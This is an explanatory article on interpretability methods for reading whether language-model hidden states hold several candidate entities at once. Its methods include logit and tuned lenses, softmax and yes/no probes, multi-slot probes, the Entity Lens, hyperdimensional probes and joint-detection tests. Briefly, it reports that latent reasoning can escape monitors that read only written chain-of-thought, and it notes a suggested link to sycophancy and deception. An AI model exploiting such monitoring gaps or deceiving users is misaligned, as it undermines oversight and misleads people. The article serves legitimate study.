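# Probing Language Models for Several Candidate Entities at Once

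## What does it mean for a model to represent several entities at once?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Along the way it produces thousands of intermediate vectors (lists of numbers), and interpretability researchers try to work out what those vectors encode. Some of them study how the vectors encode entities, which can be people, objects, places, or possible answers to a question. When several entities are still possible in a task, the vectors might represent all of them at once, represent them one after another, or represent only one.

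Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, use the example of asking for the first letter of the name of the colour of a common banana. A person will probably think "yellow" before answering "y", and a model might do something similar. Yellow would then be the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the two steps. But the model might instead look up "first letter of the colour" as a single fact about bananas, or it might have only a statistical association between the words "banana", "colour" and "letter" and the answer "y". Or the first step might produce several colours, yellow along with brown and green, and the second step might then operate on all of them at once. Shalev and colleagues argue for this last explanation. The model prints the same letter in every case, so we can't tell from the answer alone which explanation is right.

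Representing several entities at once matters partly because it could let a model reason in parallel. A model that writes out its reasoning has to choose one word at each step, and so one branch of its search. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer model can search a graph in far fewer steps than the best known method with written steps, if one vector carries several branches.

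A lot of reasoning also happens before the model writes it down. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites controlled evidence that models can recall a bridge entity and use it before they write it. Someone who monitors only the written text will not see the entity at that stage, or any alternatives that were discarded without being written.

A model that represents several entities also has to track which facts belong to which entity. A text about a red square and a blue circle contains the same four properties as a text about a blue square and a red circle. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) study how a model keeps track of such pairings when a text describes several characters in a row. They suggest, but do not test, that vectors that can hold information about two people could play a part in sycophancy and deception, where a model has to track the user's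 view alongside another one.

### Tokens, layers, hidden states and probes

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward component transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this as a running sum, in which the vector after layer 30 equals the starting vector plus everything that the attention and feed-forward components of layers 1 to 30 have added. It makes sense to ask whether a model represents several entities at once because one sum can include contributions from different sources.

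A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) examines models including QwQ-32B, which has 64 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers each, so a question of 20 tokens gives 1,280 hidden states. A claim that a model represents several entities "at once" therefore needs to specify which hidden states it covers. If Alice's height is readable at the word "Alice" and Bob's at the word "Bob", the model has information about both people, but no single hidden state necessarily contains both heights.

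After the last layer, the model applies its output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary (about 150,000 rows in QwQ-32B). To score a token, the model multiplies each number in that token's row by the matching number in the hidden state and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers can also apply this matrix to the hidden state from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest there, a technique called the logit lens.

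A probe is the other common tool for reading hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard method. The researcher runs the model on many texts for which some property is known, such as an object's colour, and stores the hidden states from a chosen layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the property from these states, without changing the model. If the classifier also predicts well on texts outside its training set, the hidden states contain information about the property in a form that this classifier can extract. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one set of weights per possible answer, so in effect it measures how far a hidden state extends in a "yellow" direction, a "brown" direction and so on.

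Belinkov's main reservation is that the classifier is separate from the model, so a good classifier score doesn't show whether the model uses the information. For example, Barez and colleagues mention that a hidden state can contain information that is left over from earlier processing and that no later layer uses.

### Five things a hidden state might be doing

Suppose a probe or the logit lens, applied to the banana question, gives some weight to each of yellow, brown and green. At least five different situations inside the model could produce this result.

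| Possibility | What the hidden states contain | In the banana question |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous representation | Two or more candidates, each readable from the same hidden state of the same example | One state, at one position after one layer, yields yellow and also brown |
| Sequential representation | Candidates one after another, at different layers, positions or reasoning steps | Yellow after layer 20, brown after layer 24 |
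| Collapsed representation | One candidate, although the input supports several | Yellow, with no trace of brown or green |
| Mixture across examples | One candidate per example, but not always the same one | Yellow for one wording of the question, brown for another |
| Generic state | The category, without any particular member | "Some colour" |

Real models fit more than one row. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 to solve a chain of inferences in written steps, the correct next entity led at the early steps and the final answer led at the end, which is a sequential pattern. When they fine-tuned it to reason in vectors instead of words, the final answer dominated from the start. The correct next entity shared the probability with its competitors only in models that they trained from scratch.

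The mixture is the easiest of the five to mistake for simultaneous representation, because researchers often average over many prompts. Suppose we word the banana question a hundred ways, and the hidden state contains only yellow for fifty wordings, only brown for thirty and only green for twenty. The average reading is 50% yellow, 30% brown and 20% green. It would be the same if every state contained all three colours in those proportions, so we can't tell from the average whether any single state contains more than one colour.

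A generic state can also mislead researchers, even when they look at a single example. Suppose that the rows for yellow, brown and green in the output matrix each consist of a shared "colour" part and a part of their own, with all these parts at right angles to one another. A hidden state containing only the shared part then raises the scores of all three words equally. But it also raises the score of purple by the same amount, and a state that raises purple as much as green probably holds no information about which colours bananas have.

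### A weak definition and a stronger one

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define a model as reasoning in superposition at a given position if its hidden state there "encodes in token space a distribution over multiple candidate continuations". Anyone with access to the model can check this using only the output matrix. But almost every hidden state meets this definition if it is taken literally, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The definition is useful only once the researcher specifies how much probability counts and which tokens qualify as candidates.

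A stronger definition requires that each candidate be separately readable from the same hidden state in the same example, and that each have its own effect on the output. In the banana case, removing only the brown part of the state should lower the probability of b. The probabilities of y and g will then rise a little, because the total must stay at one, but the ratio between them should hardly change. Likewise, removing only the green part should lower the probability of g and hardly change the ratio between b and y.

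Both demands appear in earlier work. *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023, including that a pattern of activity must carry information about something and that the system must use this information to perform its task. Barez and colleagues similarly define a feature as a structure in the model's vectors that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally matters to it. The stronger definition adds that the test applies to each candidate separately.

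Rizvi-Martel and colleagues test more than their definition requires. They check which entities receive the probability, and they also delete the intermediate reasoning vectors to see whether accuracy drops. A large drop is good evidence that the vectors matter, but it can't show that each candidate inside them matters, because the deletion removes them all at once.

A candidate may pass the stronger test for one question and fail it for another, because Harding's criterion refers to what the model uses "to perform its task." Bogdan and Lindsey found that the tokens describing one character also carry the traits of the previous character. The model they tested uses this second copy to answer who came after whom, but not to name the tall character, even though a probe can read that answer from the copy. A claim that a model "uses" an entity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which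 output the model uses it for.

### Why an uncertain output is not enough

Entropy measures how spread out a model's prediction is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads across other tokens. High entropy does not necessarily mean that the model represents several entities at once. For example, a model could give 50% to y, 30% to b and 20% to g without representing all three colours.

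A model could produce the same three numbers without representing any colour as an intermediate step. It could have learned a direct association between bananas and letters from text in which people mostly call bananas yellow but sometimes brown or green. It could also be in a generic state that reflects only how common each letter is as the first letter of a colour word. Many different internal arrangements can produce the same distribution.

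Entropy also doesn't depend on what the alternatives are. An even split between yellow and brown has an entropy of one bit, and so does an even split between an opening parenthesis and an opening brace. This matters in practice. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked at the high-entropy predictions of models that receive blended tokens as input, they mostly found competition between prepositions or punctuation marks rather than between the key entities of the problem.

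The inference also fails in the other direction. In the stories that Bogdan and Lindsey use, the candidates do not compete. If Alice is tall and Bob is calm, a hidden state can carry both facts even when the next word is almost certain. A researcher who searched only for undecided predictions would miss such a state. Even when candidates do compete, an earlier layer could hold several of them and a later layer could select one before the output.

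### Two meanings of "superposition"

The word "superposition" causes trouble in this literature because it has two meanings, and both are about putting many things into one vector.

The older sense of "superposition" in interpretability is about storage capacity. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the term for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input with its own direction in the vector space. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), on features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, uses it in the same sense. The formal criterion of Elhage and colleagues is that WᵀW has no inverse, where W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. This is always true when there are more columns than dimensions. They trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features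 were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became less often active, it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and eventually all five, arranged as a pentagon. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis that large language models do the same, although the frequent use of the term suggests more certainty.

Zhu and colleagues use "superposition" differently, to mean that a single vector holds several branches of a search at once. They compare this to quantum mechanics, with written tokens as the "collapsed states". Rizvi-Martel and colleagues test superposition in this sense, which concerns what is active in one vector on one occasion, regardless of how many features the model could store overall.

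Overcrowding and holding several candidates in one vector can each occur without the other. Zhu and colleagues' mathematical construction assumes that the token vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. That requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, so there is no overcrowding, yet one vector still contains many candidates. In the pentagon, five features share two dimensions even when only one of them is active.

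Overcrowded storage conflicts with holding several candidates at once, because it relies on few features being active at the same time, and several candidates activate several features. In the pentagon, the five directions, labeled A to E in order, have length one and are 72 degrees apart. A vector that contains only A and C is their sum, which points exactly along B. A plain linear reading therefore gives B a score of 0.62, but gives A and C, the two features actually present, only 0.19 each. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so the overlap between any two directions can be far smaller than in this example, but each additional candidate still adds some overlap.

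## How is an entity read from a hidden state?

A hidden state in QwQ-32B is a list of 5,120 numbers, none of which is labeled "yellow" or "brown". To find out which entities it represents, a researcher needs a method that turns the list into scores for entities. These methods differ in their training data and form of output, and some can't detect two entities even when the hidden state contains both.

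### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training, because it uses the model's own output matrix U to turn the hidden state h after an earlier layer into a list p of token probabilities:

p = softmax(U h)

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the lens to QwQ-32B at five evenly spaced layers after every fiftieth reasoning step, and recorded the entropy and the ten most probable tokens.

The result is meaningful only if the earlier layer encodes a word in roughly the same direction as the last layer. One reason to expect this is that each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Another, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues rely on, is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to score tokens at the output. The lens therefore measures how closely a hidden state resembles each token's input vector.

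In other models the assumption can fail. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a vector b:

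p = softmax(U(A h + b))

According to the documentation for the accompanying software, *Tuned Lens*, the correction is necessary because the representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. Training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the earlier layer's prediction and the model's final prediction. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. The training texts don't need labels because the target is the model's own output.

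That target is a drawback when looking for several entities. Suppose an early hidden state contains both yellow and brown, and later layers drop brown. If the early state already contains signs that brown will be dropped, training pushes the tuned lens to leave it out, and the researcher sees only yellow. The plain logit lens doesn't have this bias, but it may miss brown because the early layer encodes it in a different direction than the final layer does.

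Both lenses score single tokens, so at best they show the first token of a longer name, which doesn't distinguish two people called Mary.

### Restricting the logit lens to a list of entities

Most of the 150,000 or so probabilities have nothing to do with the task. Researchers therefore often keep only those of the relevant entities and rescale them so that they add up to one. If E is the list of entities, the rescaled probability of an entity e is

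q(e) = p(e) / (sum of p over all entities in E)

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call their version of this "entity-level probing". It applies the logit lens to a list of entities, without training a classifier. They use it on puzzles with invented words. In one, all daxes are both wugs and zugs, all wugs are blickets, and the question is whether a dax called Rex is a blicket or a gorple. At the first step, "wug" is the correct next entity, "zug" is a wrong neighbour, and "blicket" is the target. The remaining entities form a group called "other". The researchers track each group's share of the probability from one reasoning step to the next.

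Rescaling hides how much probability the entities originally had. Suppose the list contains only "wug" and "zug", and the logit lens gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. The other 97% is on tokens outside the list, perhaps on a comma. After rescaling, the two entities have shares of 0.67 and 0.33, which makes both look like strong candidates. Original probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 would have given the same shares, because the shares depend only on the difference between the two entities' scores and not on the scores of other tokens.

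A small total doesn't prove that the entities are absent, though. If the model spread its probability evenly over 150,000 tokens, each would get less than 0.00001, so 0.02 is about 3,000 times that amount. Rescaling can make a weak but real signal visible. The simple remedy is to report the total (0.03 in one case, 0.90 in the other) next to the shares.

The choice of list also matters. On another task, ProntoQA, the answer is "True" or "False", and neither is an entity in the puzzle. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues rescaled over the entities, about 80% of the probability fell into the "other" group. They considered the two answer words a more suitable list for this task, so they took a second reading with them.

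Group totals also hide how a share is divided within the group. A share of 0.3 for the wrong neighbours could belong to one entity or to three with 0.1 each. The published curves are averages over 300 puzzles for the fine-tuned model that reasons in vectors and 50 for the one that reasons in words, so they could show an even split even if individual puzzles do not.

### One choice among all entities, or a yes/no question for each

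A linear probe learns its own directions from labelled examples, so it doesn't depend on the output matrix. It can also read properties that a text implies without naming. For each entity e, the probe has a list of weights w and an offset b, and computes a score:

z(e) = w(e) · h + b(e)

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The researcher must then choose how to turn these scores into probabilities, and this choice determines whether the probe can detect two entities at once.

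The probe usually converts each entity's score z into a probability with a softmax, which divides exp(z) for that entity by the sum of exp(z) over all entities. Each training example has one correct label, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probe's probability for that label. The alternative is a separate yes/no detector for each entity, with probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each training example then has a yes or no label for every entity, and several can be yes.

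Suppose a probe for banana colours gives a score of 4 to every colour the hidden state contains and −4 to every other colour. The two formulas give very different results for these scores.

| Colours in the hidden state | Softmax (yellow, brown, green) | Yes/no detectors (yellow, brown, green) |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Yellow and brown | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.02 |
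| All three | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 |
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |

With a softmax, adding brown to the state halves the probability of yellow because the probabilities must add up to one, even though the score for yellow is still 4. The softmax also gives the same output for a state with all three colours as for a state with none, because raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. A state that contains a single colour, encoded too unclearly for the probe to distinguish yellow from brown, would also produce the 0.50 and 0.50 in the second row.

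Yes/no detectors remove the competition between entities from the formula, but the training data can reintroduce it. If every training text is about exactly one colour, yellow is reliable evidence against brown. The brown detector can learn to put a negative weight on the yellow direction, and it will then underrate brown in a state that contains both. A researcher who wants to detect several entities at once should therefore include training texts with two colours and with none, as well as texts with one.

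### The multi-slot probe

Yes/no detectors could detect both "patient" and "curious" in a hidden state, but not which trait belongs to Alice and which to Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe separately predicts which of 15 traits each character has. Each character has exactly one trait, so a softmax over traits causes no problem here, and the predictions for different characters don't compete with one another.

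The training data consist of 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. The descriptions imply a trait through behaviour, such as collecting smooth stones from riverbeds. Bogdan and Lindsey run Qwen3-32B on these prompts and store the hidden state at the full stop of every sentence, after layer 45 of 64. This gives 32 hidden states per prompt. Each state receives one label for every character introduced so far, so a full stop in the third character's description has three labels. A prompt therefore supplies 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 labelled cases.

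The probe has two kinds of parts. The first is a bank of K linear classifiers, which are the slots. Each slot has its own set of directions for the 15 traits, and all characters share the same slots. Slot k computes a list of trait scores from the hidden state h:

z(k) = W(k)ᵀ h

The other part is a router for each character, which computes K weights from the same hidden state. The weights add up to one and determine how much each slot counts for this character:

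α(e) = softmax(R(e)ᵀ h)

To predict the trait of character e, the probe adds up the scores from all slots, multiplied by that character's weights, and applies a softmax over the traits:

p(e) = softmax(α(e,1) z(1) + … + α(e,K) z(K))

For example, a probe with two slots and two traits can give different answers for Alice and Bob from the same hidden state, at a full stop in Bob's description. Slot 1 gives "patient" a score of 0 and "curious" a score of 3, while slot 2 gives them scores of 3 and 0. Alice's router puts a weight of 0.1 on slot 1 and 0.9 on slot 2, so her combined scores are 2.7 for "patient" and 0.3 for "curious", and the softmax gives "patient" a probability of 92%. Bob's router has the opposite weights, so "curious" gets a probability of 92% for him, and neither prediction reduces the other.

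The loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses over all labelled cases, and training adjusts the slots and the routers together. The labels do not specify a role for any slot. Bogdan and Lindsey named one slot "current-entity" and another "prior-entity" only after inspecting the routers' trained weights. They measured accuracy on the 20% of prompts held out from training. They split the data by whole prompts because full stops from the same prompt share context, which could inflate the accuracy if some were used for training and others for testing.

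Accuracy depends strongly on the number of slots. With one slot, the routers have only one option to select, so the probe gives the same answer for every character at a given full stop. If it always named the current character's trait, it would be right in 32 of the 144 cases, or 22%, plus the cases where another character happens to share that trait. Actual accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two, 54.2% with three and 56.3% with four, the number Bogdan and Lindsey used, and then levelled off.

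They also tried a simpler approach, training an independent linear classifier for each combination of full stop and character. These classifiers averaged 50.3%. Each gets only one example per prompt, whereas a shared slot can learn from Alice's trait in Bob's description and from Bob's trait in the next description. The independent classifiers showed broadly the same pattern of strong and weak positions, so the routing probably did not produce it.

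The multi-slot probe always outputs probabilities for a character that add up to one, even if the hidden state contains nothing about that character. A missing character therefore shows up as a flat distribution or as low accuracy over many prompts. The researcher also has to know in advance how many characters there are and in what order they appear, because each router is assigned to a position in that order.

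### Names of several tokens

The methods described so far all choose from a fixed list of tokens or labels. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) introduces the Entity Lens, which has the model generate a name token by token instead. The method takes a hidden state from one run and feeds it into a fresh run of the same model in place of an input token's vector. A second, trained vector serves as the instruction to produce a name.

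Training changes only this second vector, called a task vector, and each layer has its own. The training data come from CoNLL-2003, a collection of sentences with marked names. Morand and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of a name and adjust the task vector to maximize the model's probability of reproducing the whole name. In their test set, 87% of the names have two or more tokens, and the logit lens could show only part of each of these names.

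The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. This measure is strict: "New York City" counts as an error if the text had "NYC". As a control, Morand and colleagues trained new task vectors to reproduce random sequences of three tokens, and the best-performing model, Phi-2, reproduced only 9%. The hidden state at the end of a name therefore contains more than a record of the last few tokens.

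In a second version, the model also receives the original text, and Phi-2's accuracy rises from 64% to 93%. But the model can now copy the name from the text, so the hidden state only needs to contain enough information to pick out the right name. The version without the text is therefore a better test of what a hidden state contains.

The Entity Lens can also read a hidden state at a word that isn't a name. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it produces Paris for "City of Lights" and the Eiffel Tower for "landmark". However, it gives only one name per hidden state. If a state contained both the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, the output would probably name only one of them. Morand and colleagues suggest using beam search, which follows several likely continuations in parallel, to get a ranked list. Such a list would need careful interpretation, because "NYC" and "New York City"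 would take up two places while referring to one entity.

One of their experiments suggests what happens when a single vector contains several things. They averaged the input vectors of all the tokens in a name and asked the model to reproduce the name from the average. It succeeded for 51% of the names, compared with 33% when it received only the last token's vector. In some of the failures, the model recovered the right pieces but put them in the wrong order, such as "YALIT" for "ITALY", because the average doesn't preserve order.

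### Sets of concepts

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) designed a method that can output any number of concepts. They first give each of 2,996 concepts a random code of 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1. Any two codes are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0 ± 0.02 (the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles).

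Two operations combine the codes. Bundling adds them entry by entry and keeps only the signs, which produces a code that resembles each of its parts. In a bundle of three concepts, for example, each part agrees with the bundle in about 75% of the entries, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.5. Binding multiplies two codes entry by entry and serves to link a pair, such as a country and its currency. The analogy "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso" thus gets the code

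(Denmark ⊙ krone) + (Mexico ⊙ peso)

where ⊙ stands for binding. Bronzini and colleagues run a language model on about 396,000 such analogies without the last word, so the model sees "Denmark : krone = Mexico :". They then train a neural network with three layers to convert the model's hidden states into the code of the complete analogy.

To read the network's output, the researcher multiplies it by the code for Mexico. Every entry of that code is 1 or −1, so multiplying it by itself gives 1 everywhere and it drops out. This leaves the code for peso plus a product of the codes for Mexico, Denmark and krone. That product resembles none of the 2,996 codes and acts as noise. A concept counts as present if its code has a cosine above 0.1 with what is left.

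Bronzini and colleagues tested six models on analogies with a different wording ("Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to"). On average, the method found the second pair (here, Mexico and peso) in 76% of cases. It found no concept in 12% of cases, compared with almost 30% for the logit lens. In a second experiment, on questions about short passages, they used bundling alone and trained a new network. For the question of what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from, the method found "try", "produce", "hydrogen", "solar" and "water" before the model began its answer. The last two belong to the correct answer, but finding them doesn't show that the model had already selected them, because the answers in this dataset are always phrases from the passage the model has just read.

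These sets are weaker evidence than they seem that a hidden state represents several entities at once. Bronzini and colleagues take the last token's hidden states from the second half of the model's layers, group them into five clusters of similar layers, average each cluster, and give the network the sum of the averages. If layer 20 contained yellow and layer 24 contained brown, the method could report both colours even if no single hidden state contained more than one.

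The network might also contribute knowledge of its own. It has at least 55 million parameters, and the test analogies reuse the training pairs, so it could have learned to add peso whenever it detects Mexico. Bronzini and colleagues changed the wording to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge they couldn't directly measure whether this worked.

### Scoring an answer that the researcher supplies

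A probe can also judge whether a given answer is correct. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) uses this approach to test whether models encode more facts than they express. For each candidate answer, the model reads the question together with the candidate, and a linear classifier takes the resulting hidden state and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

The training examples are questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues mostly use questions that the model answers correctly, because they assume its hidden states then contain information about which answers are right. They use the model's own answer as the correct example and sample more answers until they find a wrong one. The test questions don't involve anyone or anything that the training questions ask about, or any of their correct answers, so the classifier can't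 rely on memorised facts about them.

For each test question they collect 1,000 sampled answers and add the correct one if it is missing. They then form every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine called B58. There are two correct candidates, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect candidate. Gemma 2 9B generates "BMW" with probability 0.761 and "Volvo" with probability only 0.012, and ranking the candidates by these probabilities gets three of the eight pairs right. The probe gives 0.465 to "Volvo Buses", 0.080 to "Volvo" and at most 0.065 to any incorrect candidate, so it ranks all eight pairs correctly and K is 1. The model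 never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never generated it.

The six scores come from six hidden states, each of which contains information about a candidate because that candidate was in the input. The scores therefore don't show that "Volvo Buses" was in the hidden state before the model read the name. Once the model has read it, it can retrieve what it has stored about the company and compare that with the question. Without the name in the input, it would have to get from "Volvo B58" to the company on its own. Gekhman and colleagues compare this gap to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when people may recognise a word that they can't recall.

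High scores for two different answers therefore show only that the model can assess each answer when that answer is in the input, not that it represented both at once. To find out whether the model had already represented both, a researcher would have to read the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer appears.

### What each method can report

None of these methods gives a complete inventory of the entities in a hidden state.

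| Method | What it can report about several entities | What it cannot report |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, tuned lens | Which tokens share the probability at one position after one layer | Full names of several tokens; whether two probable tokens reflect two entities or one uncertain prediction |
| Logit lens with an entity list | How the listed entities compare with one another | How much probability lies outside the list, unless the researcher adds the total; entities not on the list |
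| Linear probe with softmax | Which entity has the highest score, and by how much | Whether all entities are present or none; whether an even split means two entities or one unclear one |
| Yes/no detectors | Any number of entities, including none, if the training data contain such cases | Which attribute belongs to which entity; entities without a detector |
| Multi-slot probe | A separate trait for each described character, from the same hidden state | A clear "absent" for a character; characters outside the fixed number and order |
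| Entity Lens | The full name of one entity, without a fixed list | A second entity in the same state |
| Hyperdimensional Probe | A set of concepts and the links between them | Whether the concepts were in the same layer; concepts without a code |
| Probe for supplied answers | How the model assesses each of several answers when it reads them | Whether any of these answers was in the state before it appeared in the input |

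## How can a test tell simultaneous representation from alternation or early commitment?

Suppose a model reads that every dax is a wug, that every dax is a zug, and that Rex is a dax. Rex is therefore both a wug and a zug, and a researcher wants to know whether the hidden state at the last full stop represents both categories. A yes/no detector for each word isn't enough. Both detectors might fire only because both words occur in the text, or each state might contain one word while the average over many texts shows two. Even if a state does contain both, one of them may not affect the model's output. The researcher therefore needs inputs that rule out the first explanation, a separate count for each example, and a way to change the hidden state and observe the output.

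### Inputs that support two candidates, one or none

Small changes of wording can alter which candidates are possible while "wug" and "zug" stay in the text:

| Prompt | Categories it supports for Rex |
|---|---|
| Every dax is a wug. Every dax is a zug. Rex is a dax. | Wug and zug |
| Every dax is a wug. Every lorp is a zug. Rex is a dax. | Wug |
| Every lorp is a wug. Every dax is a zug. Rex is a dax. | Zug |
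| Every lorp is a wug. Every lorp is a zug. Rex is a dax. | Neither |

All four prompts mention each of the two words once, in the same place. A detector that responds only to a word being mentioned will fire on all four, including the last, where neither word is related to Rex. The word mentioned later may be easier to detect, so the researcher should swap the first two sentences in half of the prompts. "Dax" also occurs three times in the first prompt and once in the last. Extra sentences about daxes can even out this difference.

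The two-candidate prompts are a poor source of training data for the detectors. A researcher who labels them "yes" for both words assumes that the model represents both at once, which is what the test is supposed to determine. The detectors could also learn to recognise this type of prompt instead of the two words. Texts that state both facts outright, such as "Rex is a wug. Rex is a zug.", can serve as the two-word training examples.

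A text can support two candidates without the model representing both. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, selected their inputs by the model's answers instead. They sampled several answers to each yes/no question from the StrategyQA dataset and kept only the questions that the model answered sometimes with yes and sometimes with no. This shows that the model can produce either answer, but each run may still have committed to one at the start, so the researcher has to look for both answers within a single run.

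### Counting joint detections

As in the banana example, an average can't reveal a mixture across examples. If a softmax probe gives wug and zug an average probability of 0.5 each over 100 two-candidate prompts, every state might contain both words, or fifty might contain only wug and fifty only zug. Adding more prompts won't help, because the averages would stay at 0.5 in either case.

The remedy is to give each word its own yes/no detector and count how often both fire on the same state, at the same layer and position of the same example. Suppose each detector fires on 90% of the states that contain its word (its hit rate) and on 10% of the states that don't (its false-alarm rate), and the detectors make their errors independently. Both will fire on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of states if every state contains both words, but on only 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% if every state contains just one of them, because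 one detector must then give a false alarm.

| What the states contain | Wug detector fires | Zug detector fires | Both fire | Neither fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words in every state | 90% | 90% | 81% | 1% |
| Wug in half of the states, zug in the other half | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| Both words in half of the states, neither in the other half | 50% | 50% | 41% | 41% |
| Wug in every state | 90% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
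| Neither word in any state | 10% | 10% | 1% | 81% |

Some of these cases differ in how often each detector fires on its own. But in the second and third rows, each word's detector fires 50% of the time, and only the joint count distinguishes them.

Real results will often lie between the rows. If a share s of the states contains both words and all the others contain one, the expected joint rate is

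J = 0.81 s + 0.09 (1 − s), so s = (J − 0.09) / 0.72

So a joint rate of 45% would mean that half of the states contain both words. With 100 prompts, the margin of error for s is about 14 percentage points, and it is larger if the prompts are small variations on a few sentences.

### What breaks the independence assumption

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the detectors' errors are independent, and they may not be. Some prompts, for example, may produce states that are hard for both detectors to read. This hardly matters for good detectors. When states contain only wug, the zug detector fires on 10% of them, so the joint rate can't exceed 10%, however closely the errors coincide. When states contain both words, the joint rate can't fall below 80%. But for weak detectors with 60% hits and 40% false alarms, the joint rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60% if every state contains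 both words and from 0% to 40% if every state contains only one, so a result of 30% would fit either case.

The error is larger if one word sets off the other word's detector. The zug detector might fire on 10% of the states that contain neither word but on 60% of those that contain wug, perhaps because the directions for the two words overlap. If the wug detector responds to zug in the same way, a pure mixture produces joint detections in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of cases. The formula for s would then put the share of states containing both words above 60%, when the true share is zero.

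The one-candidate prompts can avoid both problems. The researcher measures how often both detectors fire on prompts that support only wug, and how often they both fire on prompts that support only zug. If the model always settles on one word in the two-candidate prompts, their joint rate should lie between these two rates, whether or not the detectors' errors are independent. A clearly higher rate is evidence against a pure mixture. This comparison assumes that a state containing only wug affects the detectors in the same way whether or not the text also allowed zug.

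### A test from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same averaging problem when they studied how single brain cells respond to two objects. *Responses of Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neurons to a Plurality of Stimuli* recounts the dispute. Reynolds and colleagues measured how cells in the visual cortex of monkeys responded to a pair of objects. Averaged over trials, a typical cell's firing rate was a weighted average of its rates for the two objects alone. They concluded that the cell averages the two objects on every trial. Bundesen and colleagues pointed out that the data would look the same if the cell responded to only one object on each trial, and which object it was varied between trials.

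Caruso, Mohl and colleagues (2018), in *Single neurons may encode simultaneous stimuli by switching between activity patterns*, developed a test that distinguishes the two. They recorded neurons in an auditory region of two monkeys' brains while the animals heard sound A, sound B or both, and had to look towards each sound. For every neuron they compared the numbers of electrical pulses, or spikes, on the two-sound trials with four models:

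| Model | Spike counts when both sounds play |
|---|---|
| Single | The same distribution as for A alone, or the same as for B alone, on every trial |
| Outside | One distribution with an average above or below both single-sound averages |
| Intermediate | One distribution with an average between them |
| Mixture | The distribution for A on some trials and the distribution for B on the others |

If λ(A) and λ(B) are the average counts for the single sounds and α is the share of trials on which the neuron responds to A, the mixture model is

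F = α · Poisson(λ(A)) + (1 − α) · Poisson(λ(B))

A Poisson distribution describes random counts and has a variance equal to its average. If a neuron fires 20 times per second for A and 50 times for B, a stable intermediate rate and an even mixture of the two rates both have an average of 35. The variance distinguishes them because it is 35 for the stable rate and 260 for the mixture, where most trials have counts close to either 20 or 50.

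Caruso and colleagues calculated how probable each model was, given the data. In 72 combinations of a neuron and a pair of sounds, one model had a probability above 95%. This was the mixture model in 50 combinations and the intermediate model in 18.

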